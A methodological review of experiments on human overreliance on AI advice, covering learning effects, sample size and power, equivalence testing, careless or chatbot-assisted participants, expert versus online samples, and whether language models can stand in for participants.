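An experiment that measured only the global effect would not detect that the benefit was shrinking. The benefit could shrink because people had started either to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which. In a reliance experiment, researchers could also check whether overreliance or underreliance had risen during the task.

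#### Giving the same person advice on some trials only

Learning is a problem for designs that randomly decide, trial by trial, whether a person gets advice. Wang and Baiocchi model people who become more likely to agree with an AI the more they have used it. If such people get advice on only half the trials, they develop only about half the habit. In a long experiment, the estimated global effect on accuracy is then off by

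−(1 − share of trials with advice) × (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × full effect of habit on agreement

If advice appears on half the trials, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the habit eventually adds 20 points to agreement, the bias is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06. The experiment would therefore underestimate the gain in accuracy by 6 points. Under the same model, it would underestimate the rise in agreement with wrong advice by 10 points. Testing explanations with a same-person design carries a similar risk, because people may apply what they learn from explanations to trials without them.

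Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always get advice, some never do, and the others start or stop getting it at randomly assigned points. It can estimate all four effects without this bias, but it needs many people. In their simulations of growing agreement, it estimated the global effect more accurately than trial-by-trial randomisation only with more than about 175 people when the habit was strong and about 3,700 when it was weak. For a small online experiment that only needs the global effect, they find it more efficient to put each person in one group for the whole task.

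Few trials of algorithmic advice examine whether its effect changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 such trials from papers published between 2023 and mid-2026, and found that 51 (18.6%) did. An AI tool did the search and the first data extraction, and one of the researchers corrected many of its entries by hand, so the counts may contain some errors.

#### Comparing only the trials with initial disagreement

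Relative self-reliance counts only wrong-advice trials on which the person's first answer was right. If first answers are right on 60% of wrong-advice trials, a person who sees six of them has an average of 3.6 that count, and some people have only one or two. With the same average and spread as in the worked example, detecting a 5-point change in this measure takes about 680 people per group instead of 470. However, a 5-point effect over all wrong-advice trials could be about 8 points on the trials that count, which is easier to detect.

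Learning creates a more serious problem because it can make the trials that count differ between groups, even though the researchers assigned people at random. Wang and Baiocchi note that people's earlier experience with the AI can affect whether they would agree with it before seeing its advice.

In the next example, each case has two possible answers, and half of the wrong-advice cases are clear and half are tricky. People whose first answer is wrong keep it. People have learned from explanations on earlier trials to get more of the tricky cases right on their own, but they respond to advice as they did before.

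| | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, clear cases | 80% | 80% |
| First answer right, tricky cases | 40% | 80% |
| Right answer kept, clear cases | 90% | 90% |
| Right answer kept, tricky cases | 50% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance | 54% | 44% |

People with explanations end up with fewer wrong answers, although a 7-point fall in relative self-reliance makes the explanations look harmful. The measure falls because it now includes more of the tricky cases, where people are more easily talked out of a right answer.

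Researchers can use overreliance on all wrong-advice trials as the main outcome and report how accurate each group's first answers were. They can also collect every first answer before showing any advice, so that the explanations can't affect which trials count, although participants then have to go through the cases twice.

### How do researchers choose their sample sizes?

The 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis had an average of 309 participants, with a standard deviation of 274. With so much variation, a few large studies probably raise the average above the size of a typical study. These counts are also for whole studies, before participants are divided into groups. In the worked example, a study of 309 people could detect an effect as small as about 9 points with two groups, or about 12 points with four.

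The trials reviewed by Wang and Baiocchi are smaller still, with a median of 89 participants and a median of 28 decisions per participant. A trial of that size with two equal groups and an AI that was right 75% of the time could detect a change in overreliance of about 16 points.

Many researchers don't calculate in advance what their sample could detect. *HotSoS 25 Presentation* (Behavioural Security and Privacy Group, 2025) reports that only eight of 74 quantitative papers on usable security and privacy from 2020 and 2021 (10.8%, interval roughly 6% to 20%) used a power analysis to plan the study. Usable security is a neighbouring field, so the rate may differ in research on reliance.

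#### Assuming a medium effect

Researchers who do calculate power often start from a conventional effect size. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested values for *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) explains that he called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but warned that these terms are relative to the field and the method.

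Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested a chatbot that helps people understand what they can and can't conclude from an AI explanation. Assuming a medium effect, they calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six conditions, and they analysed 316 in total. Each person answered ten questions about the explanations. The sample was large enough for their purpose, because the chatbot raised the share of correct answers about one type of explanation from 49.3% to 76.0%.

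In the worked example, a study with 53 people per group could detect only effects of about 15 points or more. Few explanations have changed overreliance that much, so a team that copied this sample size to study overreliance would probably miss a realistic effect.

Conventional effect sizes are also easy to misapply. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a *d* of 0.25 as medium and arrives at sample sizes of 187 and 286 for different analyses. By Cohen's convention, a *d* of 0.25 is close to small, and 0.25 is medium for *f*, a different measure.

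*d* also depends on the length of the task. The same 5-point change in overreliance is a *d* of 0.10 with one wrong-advice trial per person, 0.18 with six and 0.23 with 24. Researchers who plan for a given *d* therefore haven't decided how large a change in behaviour they want to detect. Percentage points are clearer, and the chapter *Effect Sizes* recommends original units like these whenever people can interpret them intuitively.

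#### Better starting points

Researchers can use similar experiments to choose a sample size instead of relying on a rule of thumb. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports studies of how people assign responsibility when a person works with an AI. The researchers had no good estimate of the effect in advance, so they used earlier experiments on algorithms as a guide and planned for a *d* of 0.35. This required 130 people per group, and they aimed for 150 to allow for technical problems.

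*Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-study of effect sizes at CHI, meant to help researchers interpret effects and calculate power. Effect sizes from the field are more relevant than Cohen's general benchmarks. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, so a team that bases its sample size on the average published effect will probably recruit too few people.

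It is better to start from the smallest effect that would matter, as the researchers did in the ethics experiment. In their simulations, 206 people per condition gave 97% power to detect a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of choices that favour the AI.

The 97% power figure looks too high. Each person judged five dilemmas, giving 1,030 choices per condition. Even if those choices were independent, the power to detect a rise from 60% to 65% would be only about 64%. The intervals in the published results imply that it was about 38% to 45%. The main results were still significant because the effects were larger than the minimum the researchers had planned for. For example, hiding the source of the advice raised the share of choices that favoured the AI from 46.8% to 53.7%. But the interval for that change runs from roughly 2 to 12 points, wider than one would expect from a study with 97% power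 to detect a 5-point change.

Simulation is still the best way to plan a complicated experiment, because it can include differences between people and between cases. Researchers should check its results against a simple formula and publish their assumptions so that others can check them.

For each of the three plans, the table shows what effects the researchers could have detected with that group size if they had measured overreliance with six wrong-advice trials per person.

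| Study | Basis for the sample size | Planned people per group | Detectable change in overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | conventional medium effect | 53 | 15 points |
| *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* | similar earlier experiments | 130, before the allowance | 10 points |
| *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* | smallest effect of interest, by simulation | 206 | 8 points |

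None of these samples would be large enough to detect a 5-point change in overreliance reliably.

### When does a null result show that explanations make no difference?

*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether people use an AI's advice better when a language model also gives them an analysis of the decision. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Neither of the two formats of the analysis significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance compared with no analysis.

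A non-significant result like this doesn't show that the analysis made no difference. In the worked example, a study with 50 people per group would miss a true 5-point effect 85% of the time. With fewer people, it would miss the effect even more often.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin for what counts as negligible, such as 5 points in either direction, and run two one-sided tests. One has to reject a fall in overreliance of 5 points or more, and the other a rise of 5 points or more. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

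The table applies this test to four invented results, with six wrong-advice trials per person.

| People per group | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 point | −10 to 12 | −8 to 10 | no clear answer |
| 515 | 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | any effect is negligible |
| 515 | 6 points | 2.7 to 9.3 | 3.2 to 8.8 | there is an effect, and it may matter |
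| 2,000 | 2 points | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.6 to 3.4 | there is an effect, but it is negligible |

Two groups of 50 could never pass this test, because their 90% interval is ±9 points and would extend beyond the 5-point margin even if the estimate were zero. If explanations have no effect, researchers need about 515 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is below 5 points, slightly more than the 470 they need to detect a 5-point effect.

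Researchers should preregister the margin and explain why a smaller effect wouldn't matter. Otherwise they could choose a margin just wide enough for the result to pass. They can also test in only one direction. For example, an employer who wants to know whether explanations do harm needs to rule out only a rise in overreliance.

Reporting an interval makes a null result much more useful, even without a formal test. In a pilot for the ethics experiment, people rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a seven-point scale without knowing its source. The AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher than the expert's, with an interval from 0.26 lower to 0.48 higher. Readers can see from this interval that the expert's advice was at most slightly more useful on average, while the AI's could have been almost half a point better.

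The choice of cases also limits equivalence tests. If the effect of explanations varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points, six wrong-advice cases leave a 90% interval of at least ±6.7 points for cases in general. The researchers could not show that the effect on new cases is below 5 points, no matter how many people took part. They could only show that explanations make little difference on average for the six cases they tested.

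## Does deference in online samples predict deference among other people and in other settings?

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but only for the kind of people who took part and the task they did. A hospital's doctors and cases will be different. The hospital may want to predict the level of deference, such as whether its doctors will accept 60% of wrong AI recommendations, or the effect of an explanation, such as whether written reasons will raise that figure by 5 points. The level depends on anything that leads people to a wrong answer, including hard cases, tiredness and indifference. Much of this cancels out when researchers compare two groups under the same conditions, so an effect can hold elsewhere even if the level doesn't.

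### Who is answering?

Online participants who receive a fixed fee earn more per hour if they finish quickly. When the advice appears with the task, the easiest response is often to click the AI's answer, which looks like deference whatever the participant thinks of the AI. Other careless participants click at random. In a sequential design, where participants answer before seeing the advice, careless participants may leave their first answer unchanged, which looks like resistance to advice.

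Suppose attentive people doing a task with two possible answers accept 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 30% with them. The table shows what researchers would measure if a fifth of each group paid no attention.

| The inattentive fifth | Overreliance without explanations | Overreliance with explanations | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is inattentive | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
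| copy every recommendation | 52% | 44% | 8 points |
| click at random | 42% | 34% | 8 points |

Both kinds of carelessness reduce the measured effect by a fifth, but copying also raises the measured level of deference by 12 to 14 points. An online sample can therefore estimate the effect roughly correctly even when its estimate of the level is badly wrong, provided that both groups contain the same share of careless people.

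Attention checks and dropout can upset that balance. *Raising the Stakes*, the experiment in which people overrelied more under raised stakes, excluded seven of its 60 participants for low engagement and one because of corrupted data. That left 24 people under low stakes and 28 under raised stakes. If each group began with 30, the low-stakes group lost four more people than the other. Suppose its remaining members accepted 60% of wrong advice and those four additional people would have accepted all of it. Including them would raise the group's average to about 66% and shrink the barely significant difference between the groups by about 6 points.

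Lenient exclusion rules keep more of the sample. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, excluded only people who failed both attention checks. But the article gives 302 as both the number recruited and the number left after filtering, so readers can't tell how many people each group lost. Those losses matter because the missing people's overreliance is unknown. If a tenth of a group is missing, the group's true average overreliance could lie anywhere in a 10-point range.

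#### Answers from language models

Participants can also paste each question into a chatbot, or have a program complete the whole study. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, gave the materials of 156 published experiments in psychology and management to three language models. They had to adapt the prompts for 35% of the experiments, and the models are now old, but they could analyse the models' answers in the same way as human answers. Researchers therefore can't conclude from plausible answers to a text-based experiment that a person gave them.

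An attention check, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree", catches people who aren't reading but is unlikely to catch a language model, since developers train these models to follow written instructions. Very fast answers may reveal a simple program, but a program can wait before it answers.

Answers copied from an outside chatbot can lower or raise measured overreliance, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming a bias in one direction. Suppose a participant copies from a model that is right on 90% of the trials where the experiment's AI is wrong. In a two-choice task, this person has an overreliance of only 10% and appears to be excellent at spotting the AI's mistakes. But if the outside model is given the experiment's advice along with the question, it may repeat that advice.

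Supervised sessions are a stronger safeguard. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested medical students in seminar rooms, 20 at a time, and had each student draw a card for group assignment. Supervised sessions cost more than recruiting online. A team with a limited budget could run the same task online and with a smaller supervised group, then check whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

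### Trained tutors and online participants

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the other two involved people who knew the subject or used AI.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific. After a short lesson on good praise, participants judged whether tutors' messages praised students effectively, for instance by crediting effort rather than ability. Each participant judged 20 messages with each of five versions of the interface. One version had no AI, one showed only the AI's verdict, and the other three added written reasons, highlighted words or both. In each version with AI, the advice was wrong on four of the 20 messages.

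| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with advice alone | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors without AI on messages the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Overreliance, advice alone | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Overreliance, advice with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Underreliance, advice alone | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Underreliance, advice with written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |

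With advice alone, the Prolific participants accepted wrong advice about 10 points more often than the tutors (95% interval 1 to 18). But both groups made many of these errors without any AI. Wrong advice added about 14 points to the tutors' error rate and 22 points to the Prolific participants'. These increases differ by 7.5 points, with an interval of roughly -5 to 20 if people's scores in the two conditions are unrelated. The experiment suggests but doesn't establish that wrong advice swayed tutors less.

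Tutors also rejected correct advice more often, so they seem to have deferred less in general rather than detected more errors. Expertise may not be the reason, because without AI the tutors were no more accurate than the Prolific participants. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. In the hiring experiments, wrong advice did at least as much harm among human resources employees as among students.

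Written reasons had more similar effects in the two groups. Averaged over the versions with and without highlighting, they raised overreliance by about 8 points among tutors and 4 among Prolific participants. Across all participants, they raised overreliance by about 6 points (2 to 10) and lowered underreliance by about 3 points (1 to 5). Their effect may still differ between the groups, since the interval for the difference runs from about -5 to 11 points.

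Highlighted words had no clear effect on average, which agrees with the heatmap results from the hiring experiments. But when the AI's verdict came with highlighting, overreliance fell by about 2 points among tutors and rose by about 4 among Prolific participants. The interval for the difference between these changes is roughly 0 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues mention no preregistration and did not report this comparison, so it needs a new test. Still, it shows how an average effect near zero could result from different effects in different populations.

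### Written reasons also persuade people with training

The 257 medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment were in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese medical school. For each of 15 cases, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice was right about 73% of the time, and the researchers randomly assigned students to see it with or without clinical reasons. Students earned more when they put more probability on the right diagnosis.

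According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The article is inconsistent about these figures: its main table gives a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9, while the text beside the table gives a gain of 6.0 (95% interval 3.6 to 8.5) and a loss of 4.4 (0.3 to 8.6). The direction is the same in all three versions, but the interval for the loss almost reaches zero. Of the students' 3,855 diagnoses, 1,028 came after wrong advice, or about four per student.

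"Accuracy" here means the probability a student assigned to the right diagnosis, not how often the student chose it. After wrong advice, this probability averaged 14.3% without explanations and 9.4% with them.

Wrong advice had the largest effect on students who had started with the right diagnosis. Before seeing the advice, they gave that diagnosis an average probability of about 80%. Afterwards, they gave it 35.7% without explanations and 21.3% with them. Explanations made the fall larger, but most of it happened without them. Medical training evidently didn't stop students from deferring heavily.

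The researchers also calculated how accurate students must have believed the AI to be, given how far they changed their answers. In the abstract, they highlight that students overestimated the AI's accuracy by 15.2 points when it explained its advice. But students overestimated it by 10.9 points without an explanation on the same kind of cases, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 points.

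#### Evaluators of new ideas

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or with the recommendation and the reasons for it. The team classed 72 participants as experts because they worked for, sponsored or reviewed for the organiser, MIT Solve. The other 156 were volunteers from its community.

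People with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, people followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they also saw the reasons. The reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria. Lane and colleagues report that these effects were consistent across experts and non-experts. But the two groups had 72 and 156 people, so the confidence interval for a difference between them would be about twice as wide as the interval for the overall effect, and experts could respond somewhat differently without the experiment detecting it.

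Agreeing with the AI on a subjective criterion isn't overreliance, because nobody can say for certain that the advice was wrong. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), also examines the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. According to its abstract, both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it. Giving reasons with the recommendation increased compliance but didn't improve quality more than the recommendation alone did.

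The trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The experiment measures quality against the judgement of an independent expert panel, and reasons led people to reject more entries that the panel would have advanced. Results differ between versions on whether advice with reasons is better than no AI, so a citation of the experiment is unclear unless it names the version. In every version, reasons made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions.

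Wright describes all 228 people as experienced evaluators, although the first version classed fewer than a third as experts. The experiment is still valuable evidence about a real setting because its entries, criteria and many of its participants came from an actual competition.

Written reasons increased deference among tutors, medical students and competition screeners, as they did among the online participants who used Kim and colleagues' chatbot. This supports the claim that the effect has the same direction among people with some training. It is weaker evidence of the effect's size, since the experiments measured different things. Evidence from practising doctors would be more useful to a hospital than evidence from students. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and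 laypeople, which indicates that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

### Do long experiments make people more deferential?

Participants in reliance experiments often make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row. They may get bored and start accepting advice they would have questioned at the beginning. Someone who uses AI once to choose a mortgage might behave more like a participant on the first trial than on the last.

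Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people who matched 50 short biographies to professions. Some did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, some people also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Every block of five biographies contained one wrong AI recommendation, so each person saw ten.

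Overreliance rose during the task. In the single-session groups, it rose by about 13 points from the first block to the last, based on a fitted line. The average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. People may have put in less effort, become faster with practice, or come to trust the AI more.

Splitting the task into short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. A comparison of people's average scores found no significant difference between the formats (p = .208). A regression on the averages for each block found significantly higher overreliance with short sessions (p < .001), but it treats the ten blocks as independent even though the same people completed all of them. The comparison of people's scores is more trustworthy, but with about 12 people in each of the four groups, it could have missed a large difference.

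The experiment also can't show how people treat a single decision, because everyone made 50. Participants in the short sessions complained about the number of sessions, so this format may have been just as tiring. A better test would give people one decision each, with wrong advice for some of them, and compare their answers with those of people who reach the same case at the end of a long series. It would need a very large sample, since each person would contribute at most one wrong-advice trial.

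Long series of trials are realistic for some jobs. A radiologist may read dozens of scans in a day, and a hospital would want to know whether overreliance rises over the session. The order of the trials also affects the level of overreliance. In *Raising the Stakes*, the first six recommendations were always right, so people saw a wrong one only after the AI had built up a good record.

### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

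Online participants lose little if they accept wrong advice, so they might defer more than professionals do. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus reduced acceptance of wrong advice, which supports this prediction, but *Raising the Stakes* found the opposite.

In *Raising the Stakes*, participants looked for a made-up bone disease in images of virtual creatures. They first judged 40 images alone and then judged them again with advice that was wrong on 12 and came without explanations. The low-stakes group expected a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50, needed higher accuracy to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

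The raised-stakes group spent longer on their decisions with AI but overrelied on it more. It isn't clear how strongly participants felt the difference in stakes, because both groups gave the importance of their diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5, the highest possible.

The abstract also states that people deferred more to wrong advice as they spent longer deciding. The regression results don't support this. Under low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right first answer after wrong advice, with an odds ratio of 3.09. To get the figure for raised stakes, one has to multiply by the interaction:

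3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1.0

When the stakes were raised, how long participants took had almost no association with keeping a right answer. Participants chose how long to take, so even the low-stakes result doesn't show that extra time helped.

The maze and bone disease results may conflict because the AI's mistakes were easier to check in the mazes. People could prove a route wrong by tracing it, which they could not do with the bone disease images. Higher stakes may reduce overreliance only when extra effort can reveal the mistake. Nobody predicted this difference in advance. An experiment would have to vary both stakes and ease of checking to test this explanation.

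#### Losing money and running out of time

Haduong and Smith tested 302 Prolific participants under different kinds of pressure. Each person judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine and received advice that was wrong for half of the reviews. They judged eight reviews for a bonus of $0.50 per right answer, eight with an added penalty of $0.80 per mistake, and eight with a 30-second limit for earning the bonus. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words, and another saw reasons written by ChatGPT.

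With the penalty, relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people kept after wrong advice, fell by 6% without explanations and by 8% with written reasons. The researchers had expected the penalty to improve appropriate reliance. Time pressure lowered relative self-reliance with both kinds of explanation, and people finished in about 20 seconds even though they had 30.

These changes are hard to interpret because each person saw only four wrong recommendations under each kind of pressure. People get about 55% of such reviews right on their own, so only about two trials per person count toward relative self-reliance. With 100 people in a group, the interval for a change is at least about ±8 points. In the regressions, pressure significantly predicted accuracy but not relative self-reliance. The experiment suggests that rushing makes decisions worse, but it can't reliably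 show how pressure changes the effect of explanations.

A penalty of 80 cents is also a poor substitute for the consequences a doctor or a judge faces. Online experiments can test whether more money changes behaviour, but extrapolating from a small bonus to the threat of a malpractice claim requires evidence from professional settings.

### Real errors and simulated errors

Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 15 used an actual AI system and seven simulated one. Researchers who simulate an AI can choose which cases it gets wrong. A real AI is more likely to fail on cases that people also find hard, and this affects both the level of overreliance and the effect of explanations.

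The medical students provide an example. The reported averages imply that their first diagnosis was right on about 60% of cases where GPT-4o was right but only about 30% of cases where it was wrong. After wrong advice, explanations lowered the probability of the right diagnosis by 14.4 points among students who had started right and by 1.3 points among the others. The average loss was therefore about

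0.3 × 14.4 + 0.7 × 1.3 ≈ 5 points

If the researchers had spread the AI's errors randomly over the cases, students would have initially answered about half of the wrong-advice cases correctly. With the same reactions, the average loss would have been about 8 points. Explanations would have looked more harmful only because students had more correct initial answers to change.

A hospital could use the same calculation to adapt the result to its own doctors. If their initial diagnosis would be right in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the predicted loss is about 12 points. But this assumes that experienced doctors give up a right diagnosis as readily as students do, which may well be false. The calculation adjusts only for the mix of cases, so the hospital would still need to measure how often its own doctors give up a right diagnosis.

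### Could language models stand in for participants?

Doctors are expensive to recruit, and small samples give imprecise estimates. Researchers might therefore be tempted to have a language model answer as if it were a participant, since they could generate thousands of answers for little money.

The test by Cui and colleagues gives some grounds for optimism. They used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to generate as many answers for each of the 156 experiments as the original had participants. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the significant main effects reappeared in the same direction, as did 46% to 63% of the significant interactions. Newer models might perform differently.

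However, the simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. When the original experiment had found no significant effect, the models still produced one 68% to 83% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest that the simulations may reveal real effects that noise in human answers had hidden, but also recognise that many could be false positives.

This is a serious problem for research on explanations, where it is often unclear whether an effect exists. Simulations produced significant results about as often when people had shown no significant effect as when they had shown one. A simulated finding that highlighted words reduce overreliance should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether they do so in people.

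Generating more simulated answers reduces the sampling error for the model's behaviour, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the model and people. Suppose explanations raise overreliance by 4 points among people and by 10 points in a model's simulated answers. With 100 simulated participants, the confidence interval around 10 is wide and may include 4, but with 100,000 it is very narrow and excludes 4.

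A language model's good record on past experiments also doesn't validate its new estimate of deference. Cui and colleagues chose experiments in which participants read a scenario and responded to it, and excluded those that observed behaviour or followed people over time. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was significant and in the same direction as the original, so a model could score well and still get the level of response wrong in every condition. GPT-4's record also varied by topic, with 76.8% of main effects reproduced in studies without race as a variable and 41.5% in studies with it.

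Reliance on AI may be especially hard to simulate with a language model. People often accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, but a language model doesn't get tired or distracted, as Cui and colleagues note. A model may also know the answer to a question that most participants find hard, so it would give fewer wrong answers before seeing the advice. Researchers could instruct it to act like a tired novice, but they would then have to decide how often a tired novice accepts wrong advice, which is what the experiment was supposed to measure.

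To validate simulated answers for a new task, researchers need people to do that task. They could test people on some cases, settle on the prompts and model version, and then see how well the simulation predicts people's overreliance on the remaining cases. They should check the level of overreliance and the effect of explanations on it separately, because a model could predict one correctly and get the other wrong. A successful test would apply only to similar people and cases, and only to that version of the model for as long as it remains available.

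Simulated answers are more useful before an experiment begins. Researchers can use them to find confusing instructions, check that the software records every answer, and test the analysis code before they preregister it. None of these uses requires the model to defer to advice as often as people do.
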